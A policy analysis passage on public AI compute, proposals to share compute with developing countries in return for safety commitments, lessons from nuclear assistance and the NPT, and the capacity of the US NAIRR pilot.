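A growing cluster makes the conflict easier to manage, since advocates can ask for part of the new capacity instead of taking time from current users. Reserving 5% of the AIRR after its planned twentyfold expansion would give safety researchers as much compute as the whole AIRR had in 2025 and leave everyone else with 19 times that amount. Professors and startups would have little reason to complain, but safety advocates who campaigned for the expansion would share responsibility for how the other 95% was used.

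## Offers of compute to developing countries

Governments with no frontier AI developers still matter to the oversight of frontier AI. They vote at the United Nations, decide which foreign models companies may sell to their citizens, and can host data centers for firms that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Many also want compute. Some researchers have therefore suggested that richer countries share compute, or the use of their models, with countries that accept common safety rules. These researchers state the exchange openly, unlike the American groups that endorsed the NAIRR. But the most concrete plans so far, the UN's proposed fund and India's subsidized GPUs, do not depend on such an exchange.

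### What supporters of oversight would ask for

The mildest request came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, 2026. He called for talks on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A government could probably join without changing its laws.

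The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes an international registry of large computing clusters. Owners would report each cluster's location, capacity and any change of ownership. They would also verify outside users' identities and report what those users planned to do. The registry's operator would set a training compute threshold above which runs counted as high-risk. A later organization might then deny compute to people who followed unsafe practices.

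In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless work from dangerous work.

Most developing countries would lose little today by accepting these rules. Audits would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and a university in Nairobi won't exceed a threshold written for frontier models. The rules would restrict a country later, when it can afford larger training runs but has already agreed to a limit. Rules that discouraged companies from releasing open-weight models would hurt local developers sooner, just as they would hurt American academics.

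### What they could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest list of possible offers. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. A donor could share the resources needed to build AI, the use of finished systems, or money.

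Countries could jointly fund a pool of machines, much as European states fund the physics laboratory CERN, and grant time on it by agreed criteria. Donors could also subsidize cloud hours for developers in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues think either approach is more feasible than helping a country manufacture its own chips. They warn, though, that compute may achieve little without skilled people, data and reliable connections. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

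Companies or governments could make finished models cheaper. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. The World Bank defines low-income countries as those with an average annual income of $1,145 or less per person, so a subscription cost at least a fifth of average income there. Free versions and open-weight models help light users, but heavy use still costs money.

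Cash could come from taxes, company profits, or dividends on a publicly owned stake in AI firms. Recipients could spend it on whatever they lacked most, which might be electricity rather than chips.

### Proposals that attach a condition

Dennis and colleagues suggest that access to these benefits could depend on joining international safety agreements. Every country may gain if all follow common standards, but each has a reason to stay out if joining would hold back its own AI industry. Reserving benefits for members would make joining more attractive. The GovAI report cites the nuclear bargain as a model, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses a related plan called "Chips for Peace."

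Recipients of compute might also have to accept audits, safety protocols and reporting requirements. Cloud providers could classify users' workloads to check that nobody was using donated compute to train a high-risk model. Chips with built-in controls might eventually offer stronger guarantees, but they need much more research. Dennis and colleagues present all this as options. For immediate action, they favor low-risk measures that don't depend on a safety agreement, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development.

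The Future of Life Institute has proposed a different kind of condition. *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) discusses a plan for what is often called a "CERN for AI," a publicly funded research center that several countries would govern together. It recommends requiring the ability to evaluate AI safety for access to the center's compute and models. The center would need physical and digital security that outsiders could audit, and developing countries would co-own it. Researchers would thus have to be able to test a model before using the center's compute, but their governments would not have to support audits of OpenAI.

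Bello asked governments to support oversight but offered them no compute in return. She argued that a country gains autonomy when it can audit the AI systems used within its borders. She also urged India and other emerging economies to use their combined market power to demand safety documents and testing from foreign companies.

More broadly, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* calls for an international framework to spread AI's benefits and reduce its global risks, but specifies no sums or terms. The institute's earlier *GDC submission* asked the UN to assess ways of distributing AI's economic benefits to the developing world. The institute seems to favor sharing these benefits for its own sake, so its support is not a documented concession.

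Bello also helped write a longer plan, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety."

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested that India act as the donor, using its national supercomputers to provide compute credits, host multilingual models and train officials from partner countries. Safety and consent standards would apply from the start. The initiative also wanted countries at the India summit to commit to open-weight models, with safeguards against spreading dangerous capabilities. Those safeguards would be hard to enforce once people had downloaded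 the models.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) comes closest to bundling frontier model evaluation with access to AI infrastructure. It proposes a single roadmap with an annex on each. This would force a trade only if governments had to accept both annexes or neither.

### The UN's unfunded fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide." The fund would help provide models, computing power and training, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024). The advisers hoped it would encourage cooperation and compatible rules, a much less demanding aim than making compute conditional on limits to AI training.

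Member states then asked for ways to fund such work through voluntary contributions. In reply, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. For the lowest two, where private investors see little profit, it suggests a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services, funded by taxes, aid or philanthropy. The immediate goal is enough compute, data and skill to reuse models that others have trained, which is far less than frontier development requires.

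Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026, as UN News (2026) reported. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. More than 20 countries, including China, had by then nominated centers for a separate network to exchange AI expertise. In late November the fund was still a proposal and had not yet paid for any compute. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will take over the campaign for the money.

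Even a fully funded version would be modest. If the fund raised the whole $3 billion and spent a third of it on compute over five years, it could buy 400 million GPU hours at an assumed $2.50 each. That equals about 9,100 chips running nonstop for the five years, which is less than a quarter of the pool India already has, and all the qualifying countries would have to share them.

Governments have pledged smaller sums elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues cite an American pledge of $100 million in 2024 for capacity building and wider access to AI in developing countries. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced a program of similar size in 2023. Neither sum was for compute alone.

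### What the India summit produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. In the leaders' session, governments called for fair access to compute, data and foundation models, and stressed safety, ethics and human rights, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* describes another session, which covered estimates of the GPU hours needed and ways to attract investors. Its participants included the Rockefeller Foundation and the Indian official who chaired the summit's working group on sharing AI resources.

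The summit's declaration called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" essential to building trust, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Analysts had predicted that the summit's broad agenda would make strong pledges unlikely. Bello expected commitments to AI infrastructure in India, such as data centers, to double from $70 billion to $140 billion, but that investment would go to one large market and do little for Malawi or Nepal.

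### India pays for its own GPUs

India's program shows that a large developing country can subsidize compute without a donor. Users of its pool of about 38,000 GPUs pay roughly 72 cents an hour, and the government pays another 56 cents, assuming 90 rupees to the dollar.

If users kept every chip busy for a year, they would use about 335 million GPU-hours, and the subsidy would total roughly $186 million. The hours the government had approved by August imply a subsidy of only about $5 million, though that may not include India's home-grown foundation models. The whole IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for much besides compute, has a budget of $1.25 billion. The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to four or five GPUs running for a year. That is useful to a university group or a small company but too little to threaten a frontier lab.

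The mission also includes a program called Safe and Trusted AI, under which India set up its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The mission's budget therefore covers both compute and safety research, but India has not announced that either depends on the other. Foreign governments did not impose safety terms because they did not fund the mission.

Outsiders have little to offer India, because a few thousand donated chips would add to a pool that already has spare capacity. India might care more about a guaranteed supply of the newest chips or early access to closed models, which its own subsidy cannot provide. A small country with no national cluster would value the same few thousand chips far more, but its support would matter less.

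### Whether any government has changed its mind

The sign of a successful offer would be a government that had opposed or ignored frontier oversight, received compute or a credible promise of it, and then supported oversight. No developing country has publicly done this. The UN's fund can't have bought any government's support because it doesn't have the money, though some governments may have hoped to gain from it later.

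Support for AI oversight has grown even though the compute clusters offered to developing countries have not been built. Global Issues reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Recent cyberattacks and the labs' own warnings are more likely causes of this growth than the offers of compute.

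Barbados, for example, wants both oversight and compute. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in Bridgetown that a frontier lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency had to be a condition of buying it. Participants at the summit urged support for keeping frontier AI under human control, and separately proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's account does not suggest that they offered support for human control in return for the GPUs. A small country that buys its AI from abroad has good reason to want the seller regulated, whether or not anyone gives it chips.

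The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 but signed the Indian summit's statement a year later. The wording and politics of the two statements explain this change better than any hope of subsidized GPUs, since the United States is a rich country.

Developing countries may want influence over the rules more than they want compute in exchange for accepting them. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked for national rules that work together without being identical and a real role for poorer countries in writing safety standards. It also asked for financed, measurable progress on compute and other gaps. The list includes no objection to audits of frontier labs, but a government that wants a say in drafting the standards may not accept GPU hours as a substitute.

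French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested using market access as leverage instead of gifts. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling their products. This puts the condition on AI developers, whose behavior oversight is meant to change, and takes no compute away from poor countries. It works best for countries or blocs whose customers companies are unwilling to lose.

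### The charge of technology denial

Critics of conditional access say it repeats an old pattern in which powerful countries withhold technology in the name of safety and keep its advantages for themselves. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so if it offers those chips with conditions attached, it can appear to be setting terms for lifting its own restrictions.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that such schemes are likely to strengthen the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research and rarely receive the resulting products on fair terms. They also cite space exploration, which the UN said should benefit everyone but which has mostly benefited the major powers. Wiaterek later helped write the framework that includes non-proliferation, so her criticism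 of existing practice is not a rejection of all conditions.

A donor could also require recipients to use its companies' cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models. And it could withdraw the benefit after the recipient had come to rely on it, which, Dennis and colleagues note, might leave the country worse off than before. Let A be the value of continued access, w the chance that the donor withdraws it, D the damage from losing it and c the cost of the safety conditions. Accepting makes sense if

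A × (1 − w) − D × w > c.

Suppose, with invented values, that A is 10, D is 15 and c is 3. If the chance of withdrawal is 10%, the left side is 7.5 and the country should accept. At 30% it is 2.5 and the country should refuse, even though the conditions are no stricter. Reliable supply can therefore matter as much as lenient terms. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7, a group of rich democracies, for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data and models. Such guarantees would lower w.

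Defenders of conditions reply that a government that will receive the compute anyway has no new reason to accept safety rules, and that the compute may add to the danger. This argument holds only if the recipient can offer some restraint that matters. A country with a few hundred GPUs can't train a frontier model, so its promise not to do so is nearly worthless. It could be valuable, however, for that country to promise to report large foreign-owned data centers on its territory, because developers could then not use them to evade safety rules elsewhere.

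Donors could set conditions according to the size of the cluster, as Heim and Anderljung proposed for users of the US National AI Research Resource. A grant for detecting crop disease would need only ordinary safeguards, while a cluster with tens of thousands of chips would require identity checks and reporting. The accusation that donors are denying developing countries access to compute would also be much weaker if donors applied the same rules to their own companies.

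### Sharing chips or sharing the use of models

The form of the gift determines who controls it afterwards.

| What the donor shares | What the recipient can do | What the provider can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | Train, adapt or run any model the chips can handle | Withhold replacements and support |
| Cloud hours | Do the same work until the hours run out | Check users and workloads, or end access |
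| A closed model through an interface | Ask it questions and build applications | Monitor use, block requests or end access |
| An open-weight model | Run and modify it, with enough compute | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall the copies |

Chips keep working after a quarrel with the donor, which suits a government that wants independence but gives safety advocates little lasting influence. Cloud hours preserve that influence but leave the recipient at risk of losing access. Access to a closed model requires the least local expertise and may bring economic benefits soonest, but it does the least to reduce dependence on foreign companies.

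Sharing models instead of chips is safer when the provider can monitor use, but it doesn't always reduce the danger. A frontier model that helps someone design a weapon is more dangerous than a cluster too small to train such a model. Chips are also hard to misuse at scale without skilled staff, whereas a capable model supplies some of that skill.

The regional GPU pools proposed in Bridgetown could be a compromise. If several countries owned a pool jointly, no single donor could switch it off, and the owners could write the rules for large training runs together. They would probably find these rules easier to accept than a donor's.

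Such a pool could also support safety work that rich countries neglect. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers who speak those languages could use the pool to find failures that laboratories in California miss. Bello advises governments to treat their language data as an asset and to negotiate fair payment and technology transfer for it. Compute could then be part of what developers give in exchange for better safety tests, without requiring any promise about frontier rules.

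## Nuclear assistance in return for restraint

Proposals to share AI with countries that accept safety rules borrow from nuclear policy. Since the 1950s, governments with advanced nuclear industries have helped others build reactors and train scientists, and have asked them to forgo nuclear weapons. Researchers can check what the recipients did with this help, which nobody can yet do for AI. They disagree about whether the help spread nuclear weapons, and have paid less attention to whether it persuaded governments to accept rules against them.

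### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed narrowly at preventing catastrophes. Monitoring large compute providers would help them find the developers to regulate.
2. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
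3. Members would stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. They would protect model weights from theft, control exports of chips and perhaps limit sales of cloud compute.

O'Keefe describes the second commitment as compensation for the burdens of the other two. Recipients could choose among subsidized use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, capacity to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The threat is plausible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe also calls sharing AI's gains a moral imperative, so he would presumably want some sharing even if recipients gave nothing in return.

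He worries that a recipient could quit the agreement and keep the compute and model weights. A provider can stop supplying most of the benefits on his list, which reduces that danger, but he leaves the design problem unsolved. He also expects the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement.

### What the nuclear trade promised

President Eisenhower set out the original offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’*, describes the agency's purpose as reducing governments' incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. It gives technical help and runs safeguards, which check that nobody is misusing civilian facilities or diverting nuclear material.

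The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (quoted in Volpe 2017) and directs members to share equipment and knowledge. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) calls this a system of "rewards and benefits" for giving up weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

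Article IV has a weakness that any AI version would share, because most of the technology needed for dangerous uses also has peaceful ones. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they run longer, bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. A government can pursue either technology while citing its treaty rights, as Iran did with enrichment.

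Suppliers have added their own conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), the United States must conclude a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. Congress reviews the agreement, and the law sets out when cooperation must end.

### How India made a bomb from a gift

India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, and the United States sold the heavy water, a liquid that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India promised both governments it would use their contributions for peaceful purposes. Neither insisted on international inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

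CIRUS began running in 1960. It was well suited to making plutonium, and India could produce the natural uranium it burned, so Canada could not shut the reactor down by withholding fuel. By the mid-1960s India had also built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert.

The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The claim had some basis at the time, since American engineers had spent years studying whether nuclear blasts could dig canals and harbors. But the same device could also destroy a city, so a promise of peaceful use that allowed it did little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

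India's test is strong evidence that assistance can raise the capacity for harm. It is weaker evidence against the bargain in Article IV of the NPT, because India had refused to join the treaty. India had accepted a limit on how it used one reactor but had never agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their conditions. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), in 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

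India became an exception to this rule. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek changes to the American law that barred civilian nuclear trade with India. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, warned of far-reaching harm to nonproliferation. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India, which opened its designated civilian facilities to inspection but kept its weapons. Governments that had given up the bomb in return for nuclear technology could reasonably wonder why India could have both.

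### Whether assistance made weapons more likely

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined whether India was typical, using a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Its statistical tests and case studies found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. The relationship held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. One explanation is that trained staff and equipment make a weapons program cheaper, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to begin one.

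A signed agreement is a rough measure of help, though. In a version of Fuhrmann's data that runs to 2003, Miller counted more than 20 countries that had signed agreements on nuclear power but never begun building a power reactor. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian agreements, and statistical controls for wealth or rivalry cannot fully account for that intention.

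Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much smaller class of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance. It consists of bomb designs and technology for enrichment and reprocessing. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is easier to believe than a link with training courses, because sensitive assistance helps directly with the hardest steps. But such transfers are rare, and some suppliers probably knew that the recipient wanted nuclear weapons. France, for example, secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing facility from the late 1950s.

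Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined technical aid from the IAEA itself, which exists partly to discourage nuclear weapons. Countries that received help with the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Again, though, governments already considering a bomb had the most reason to ask for this kind of aid.

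Fuhrmann's article started a dispute in *International Security*. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to him in *Correspondence*, and he responded in the same exchange. Fuhrmann's original findings suggest that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof," whereas Kroenig's suggest that the danger lies in sensitive assistance, so suppliers can train physicists and sell reactors as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing.

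Miller doubted that even building power reactors had made much difference. He compared countries with and without an energy program, which he defined as a power reactor in operation or under construction.

| | No energy program | Energy program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb, from 1954 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
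| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions, 1945–2000 | 8.9% | 29% |

In the first row, countries with energy programs started weapons programs at more than twice the rate of other countries, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But the rates imply only about four starts among countries with energy programs and 11 among the rest. If only finished reactors count, just one start remains in the first group, and its rate is lower than that of countries without a finished reactor.

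Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialized, which itself makes a weapons program easier. After Miller accounted for this, an energy program raised the odds of starting a weapons program by an estimated 40%, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Seven of his nine statistical models estimated a slightly negative effect of energy programs, and none showed a clear effect in either direction.

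Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power because weapons programs are rare. The tests cannot rule out a moderate effect, and a 40% rise in the odds of a new nuclear weapons program would worry most governments. The comparison of success rates is just as fragile. If North Korea, which briefly had foreign-designed power reactors under construction, counts as having an energy program, the rates become five of ten with an energy program and two of seven without one.

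He also left out research reactors, such as CIRUS, because he wanted to study electricity programs. His results therefore offer little reassurance about the kind of help India received, and don't refute Fuhrmann's broader claim about small-scale assistance.

Miller explains the weak link by arguing that energy programs make weapons technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign contractors, inspectors and visible reactors give intelligence agencies more to watch. American analysts were much less likely to miss the progress of a weapons program when the country also had an energy program, though they overestimated it almost half the time. Such countries were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year, and they had more to lose from a break in nuclear trade.

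Governments created many of these obstacles deliberately, because they feared that reactors would lead to bombs. So Miller's reassuring result applies to assistance that comes with inspections and suppliers willing to cut it off, both of which the aid that built CIRUS lacked.

### Whether it won support for the rules

A country becomes a nuclear power only if its government tries to build a bomb and the program succeeds. If assistance raises the chance of success by half but lowers the chance of trying by a third, the two effects cancel. Supporters of the bargain therefore need evidence that the offer of technology made governments more willing to hold back.

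Nearly every country has joined the NPT, but the offer in Article IV may not be the reason. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, partly credits American promises to defend allies for limiting the spread of weapons. Other governments had no enemy that would justify a bomb and gave up little by signing. There is also no comparison group, since every country received the same offer.

American officials tend to present the trade as firm. In 2018 remarks on New Paradigms Forum, one official said that nuclear technology cooperation depends on the nonproliferation regime. But in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that suppliers signed agreements mostly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally. He found very little support for the idea that they were promoting nonproliferation. The IAEA's technical aid looks somewhat more like a reward, because countries at odds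 with Washington tend to receive more of it after making large nonproliferation concessions.

The best evidence that supplying nuclear technology secured restraint comes from countries that needed the supply to continue. Taiwan began building power reactors in the 1970s, soon after starting a weapons program. It imported more than 80% of its energy at the time. When the United States demanded changes to Taiwan's nuclear program in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials at one meeting said they had to agree. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

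South Korea faced similar pressure. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul abandoned a planned reprocessing plant, and the United States threatened to end nuclear supplies. Both South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s. They also feared losing American military protection, so the threat to their nuclear supplies doesn't fully explain their decisions.

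Sweden came to depend on American nuclear fuel almost by accident. It had planned to produce electricity and bomb plutonium in the same reactors, but by 1963 officials in its energy program had concluded that reactors burning enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States would supply the fuel on condition of inspections, and it kept the price low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason, among several, that Sweden never built a bomb.

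In all three countries, the supplier's power came from what it could still withhold. There is little evidence from any of the three that earlier assistance had earned lasting goodwill.

North Korea made the most explicit trades. It joined the NPT in 1985 in return for a Soviet promise to help it build power reactors. The Soviets never began construction, and North Korea did not formally declare its own reactors to the IAEA until 1992. In a second deal, in 1994, it froze its plutonium program in exchange for two power reactors from an American-led consortium. The consortium started construction in 2002 and halted it the next year, after American officials concluded that North Korea was secretly working on enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The 1985 deal secured only a signature, but the 1994 deal was worthwhile because it stopped plutonium production for about eight years.

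### How far the comparison applies to compute

Nuclear fuel and advanced AI chips both come from a small number of suppliers. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2024 O'Keefe wrote that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips. A small group of governments could therefore enforce conditions on compute if they agreed with one another.

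The nuclear cases also suggest that it is better to share AI in ways the supplier can cut off. Cloud hours and access to a closed model resemble the fuel that Taiwan had to keep buying. A donated cluster is closer to the CIRUS reactor, which kept running after Canada had lost any say over it. This supports O'Keefe's preference for sharing the use of AI.

Inspection is much harder for AI than for nuclear material, and even nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Nuclear inspectors can weigh fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a plant that handles plutonium must account for what enters and leaves. Inspectors could count chips too, but they could not tell from the count whether the chips were modeling proteins or training a system that helps people design weapons. O'Keefe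 hopes for hardware that could verify how owners have used their chips, but concedes that nobody knows how well it would resist a determined government.

The results of computing also spread more easily than plutonium. A country that gives away plutonium has less left, and the recipient can use it only once. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and a published training method is available to every laboratory. A donor can prevent further training runs by cutting off a recipient's compute, but it can't take back the results of earlier runs.

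O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material for bombs. A chip is more like a reactor, which is useful to most of its owners but can help a few of them make something dangerous. Sharing chips should therefore do more good than sharing bomb material, and withholding chips is harder to defend.

Chips for Peace is fairer than the NPT in one respect. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while its other members gave up the option of building them. O'Keefe's first commitment would fall mainly on the countries that lead in AI, because they have the frontier developers to regulate. Poorer countries might resent such an arrangement less if the leading countries kept their side of the agreement.

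The largest difference between the nuclear deals and domestic public compute is that in the nuclear deals, the country that received the benefit also accepted the restraint. Taiwan, for example, got reactors and gave up its nuclear weapons program. If the NAIRR or CalCompute were the concession, professors would get computing time while OpenAI or Google submitted to audits. Threatening to cut off the professors would not make either company more careful. The professors could offer only political support, and the nuclear cases contain little evidence that providing technology wins such support.

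## What a public cluster could train, and whether that adds to danger

Researchers still disagree about how much danger nuclear assistance added, but a cluster's size and uses give a rough idea of how much public compute adds. The NAIRR pilot is the best-documented American case. It was too small to train a frontier model when the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024, and its managers divided it among hundreds of projects. Those limits offer only limited reassurance, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, and the US government is planning much larger machines. Even so, a model trained from scratch on a public cluster is probably less worrying than a training method that the cluster's users publish and large firms adopt.

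### What the pilot has, and who uses it

The usual figure for the pilot's size comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It estimated the combined peak capacity of six government-supported computing resources at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 5,000 H100s. Summit, a supercomputer that the Department of Energy planned to retire in October 2024, supplied 87.5% of that capacity, so the figure describes only the pilot's first months.

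AI researchers never had the whole capacity. The machines also served other sciences, and many were nearly full. CSET estimated that AI projects received enough time for about 3.2 × 10^24 operations at peak speed, which all the machines together could perform in less than ten days.

Private donations may have been worth more than the government's machines. NSF lists $24 million of computing from Nvidia, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and a million GPU hours from another partner. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU hour, the donations total 18.6 million hours. H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly more than outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But the donors spread their gifts over many projects, and Nvidia may value its computing at more than $2.50 an hour, which would mean fewer hours.

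The pilot's budget is small. The task force that designed the NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years, which at the same price would keep about 20,000 chips running for the whole period. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reported that the House's spending bill for fiscal year 2026 included $30 million for the NAIRR. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. In September, NSF awarded another $35 million for an operations center. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the award as a five-year agreement to run a portal and support users. Little of that money will buy chips. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) supports moving the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but would cut the agency's total AI funding from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million.

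Demand for compute from the National AI Research Resource pilot has exceeded supply from the start. When NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in 2024, NSF's director said reviewers had approved of 50 but there was not enough compute for them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Allen and Taufer put the total at about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years.

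Most of the projects that NSF has described apply AI to another science or test its weaknesses. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five:

- a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases
- a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer
- a study of how attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code
- a service that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models
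- a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots

The coding study and the service for examining models are clearly useful for safety. The knot environment measures a weakness that robotics developers would like to fix, so it is closer to capabilities research. But NSF chose these five projects to show the program's range and benefits, so finding two safety projects among them is weak evidence of how the other 900 or so teams used their time. Antypas divides the pilot's computing time by field of science, but this doesn't separate safety from capabilities research, since both are mostly computer science.

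Safety has become less prominent in the NAIRR Pilot's stated priorities. The pilot's first call for proposals emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI." Its slides from 2026 listed security and trust alongside automated science, sensitive data, simulation, training, and open-source models and methods. In its evaluation plan for 2026, NSF proposed to study either the lessons or the early breakthroughs from a single priority area of the pilot, rather than the balance among areas.

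### How long a frontier-sized run would take

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both treat a model as frontier when its training takes more than 10^26 operations, so that is a useful test of a public cluster. The time required is

days = C / (P × u × 86,400),

where C is the number of operations, P the cluster's peak speed per second, u the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. Chips lose time waiting for data and recovering from failures. CoreWeave's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* calls 35–45% utilization common in large training runs, so 40% is a reasonable assumption.

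With P at 3.77 × 10^18, the whole pilot would have needed about 770 days. Few developers would start a run that long, because better methods would overtake it before it finished.

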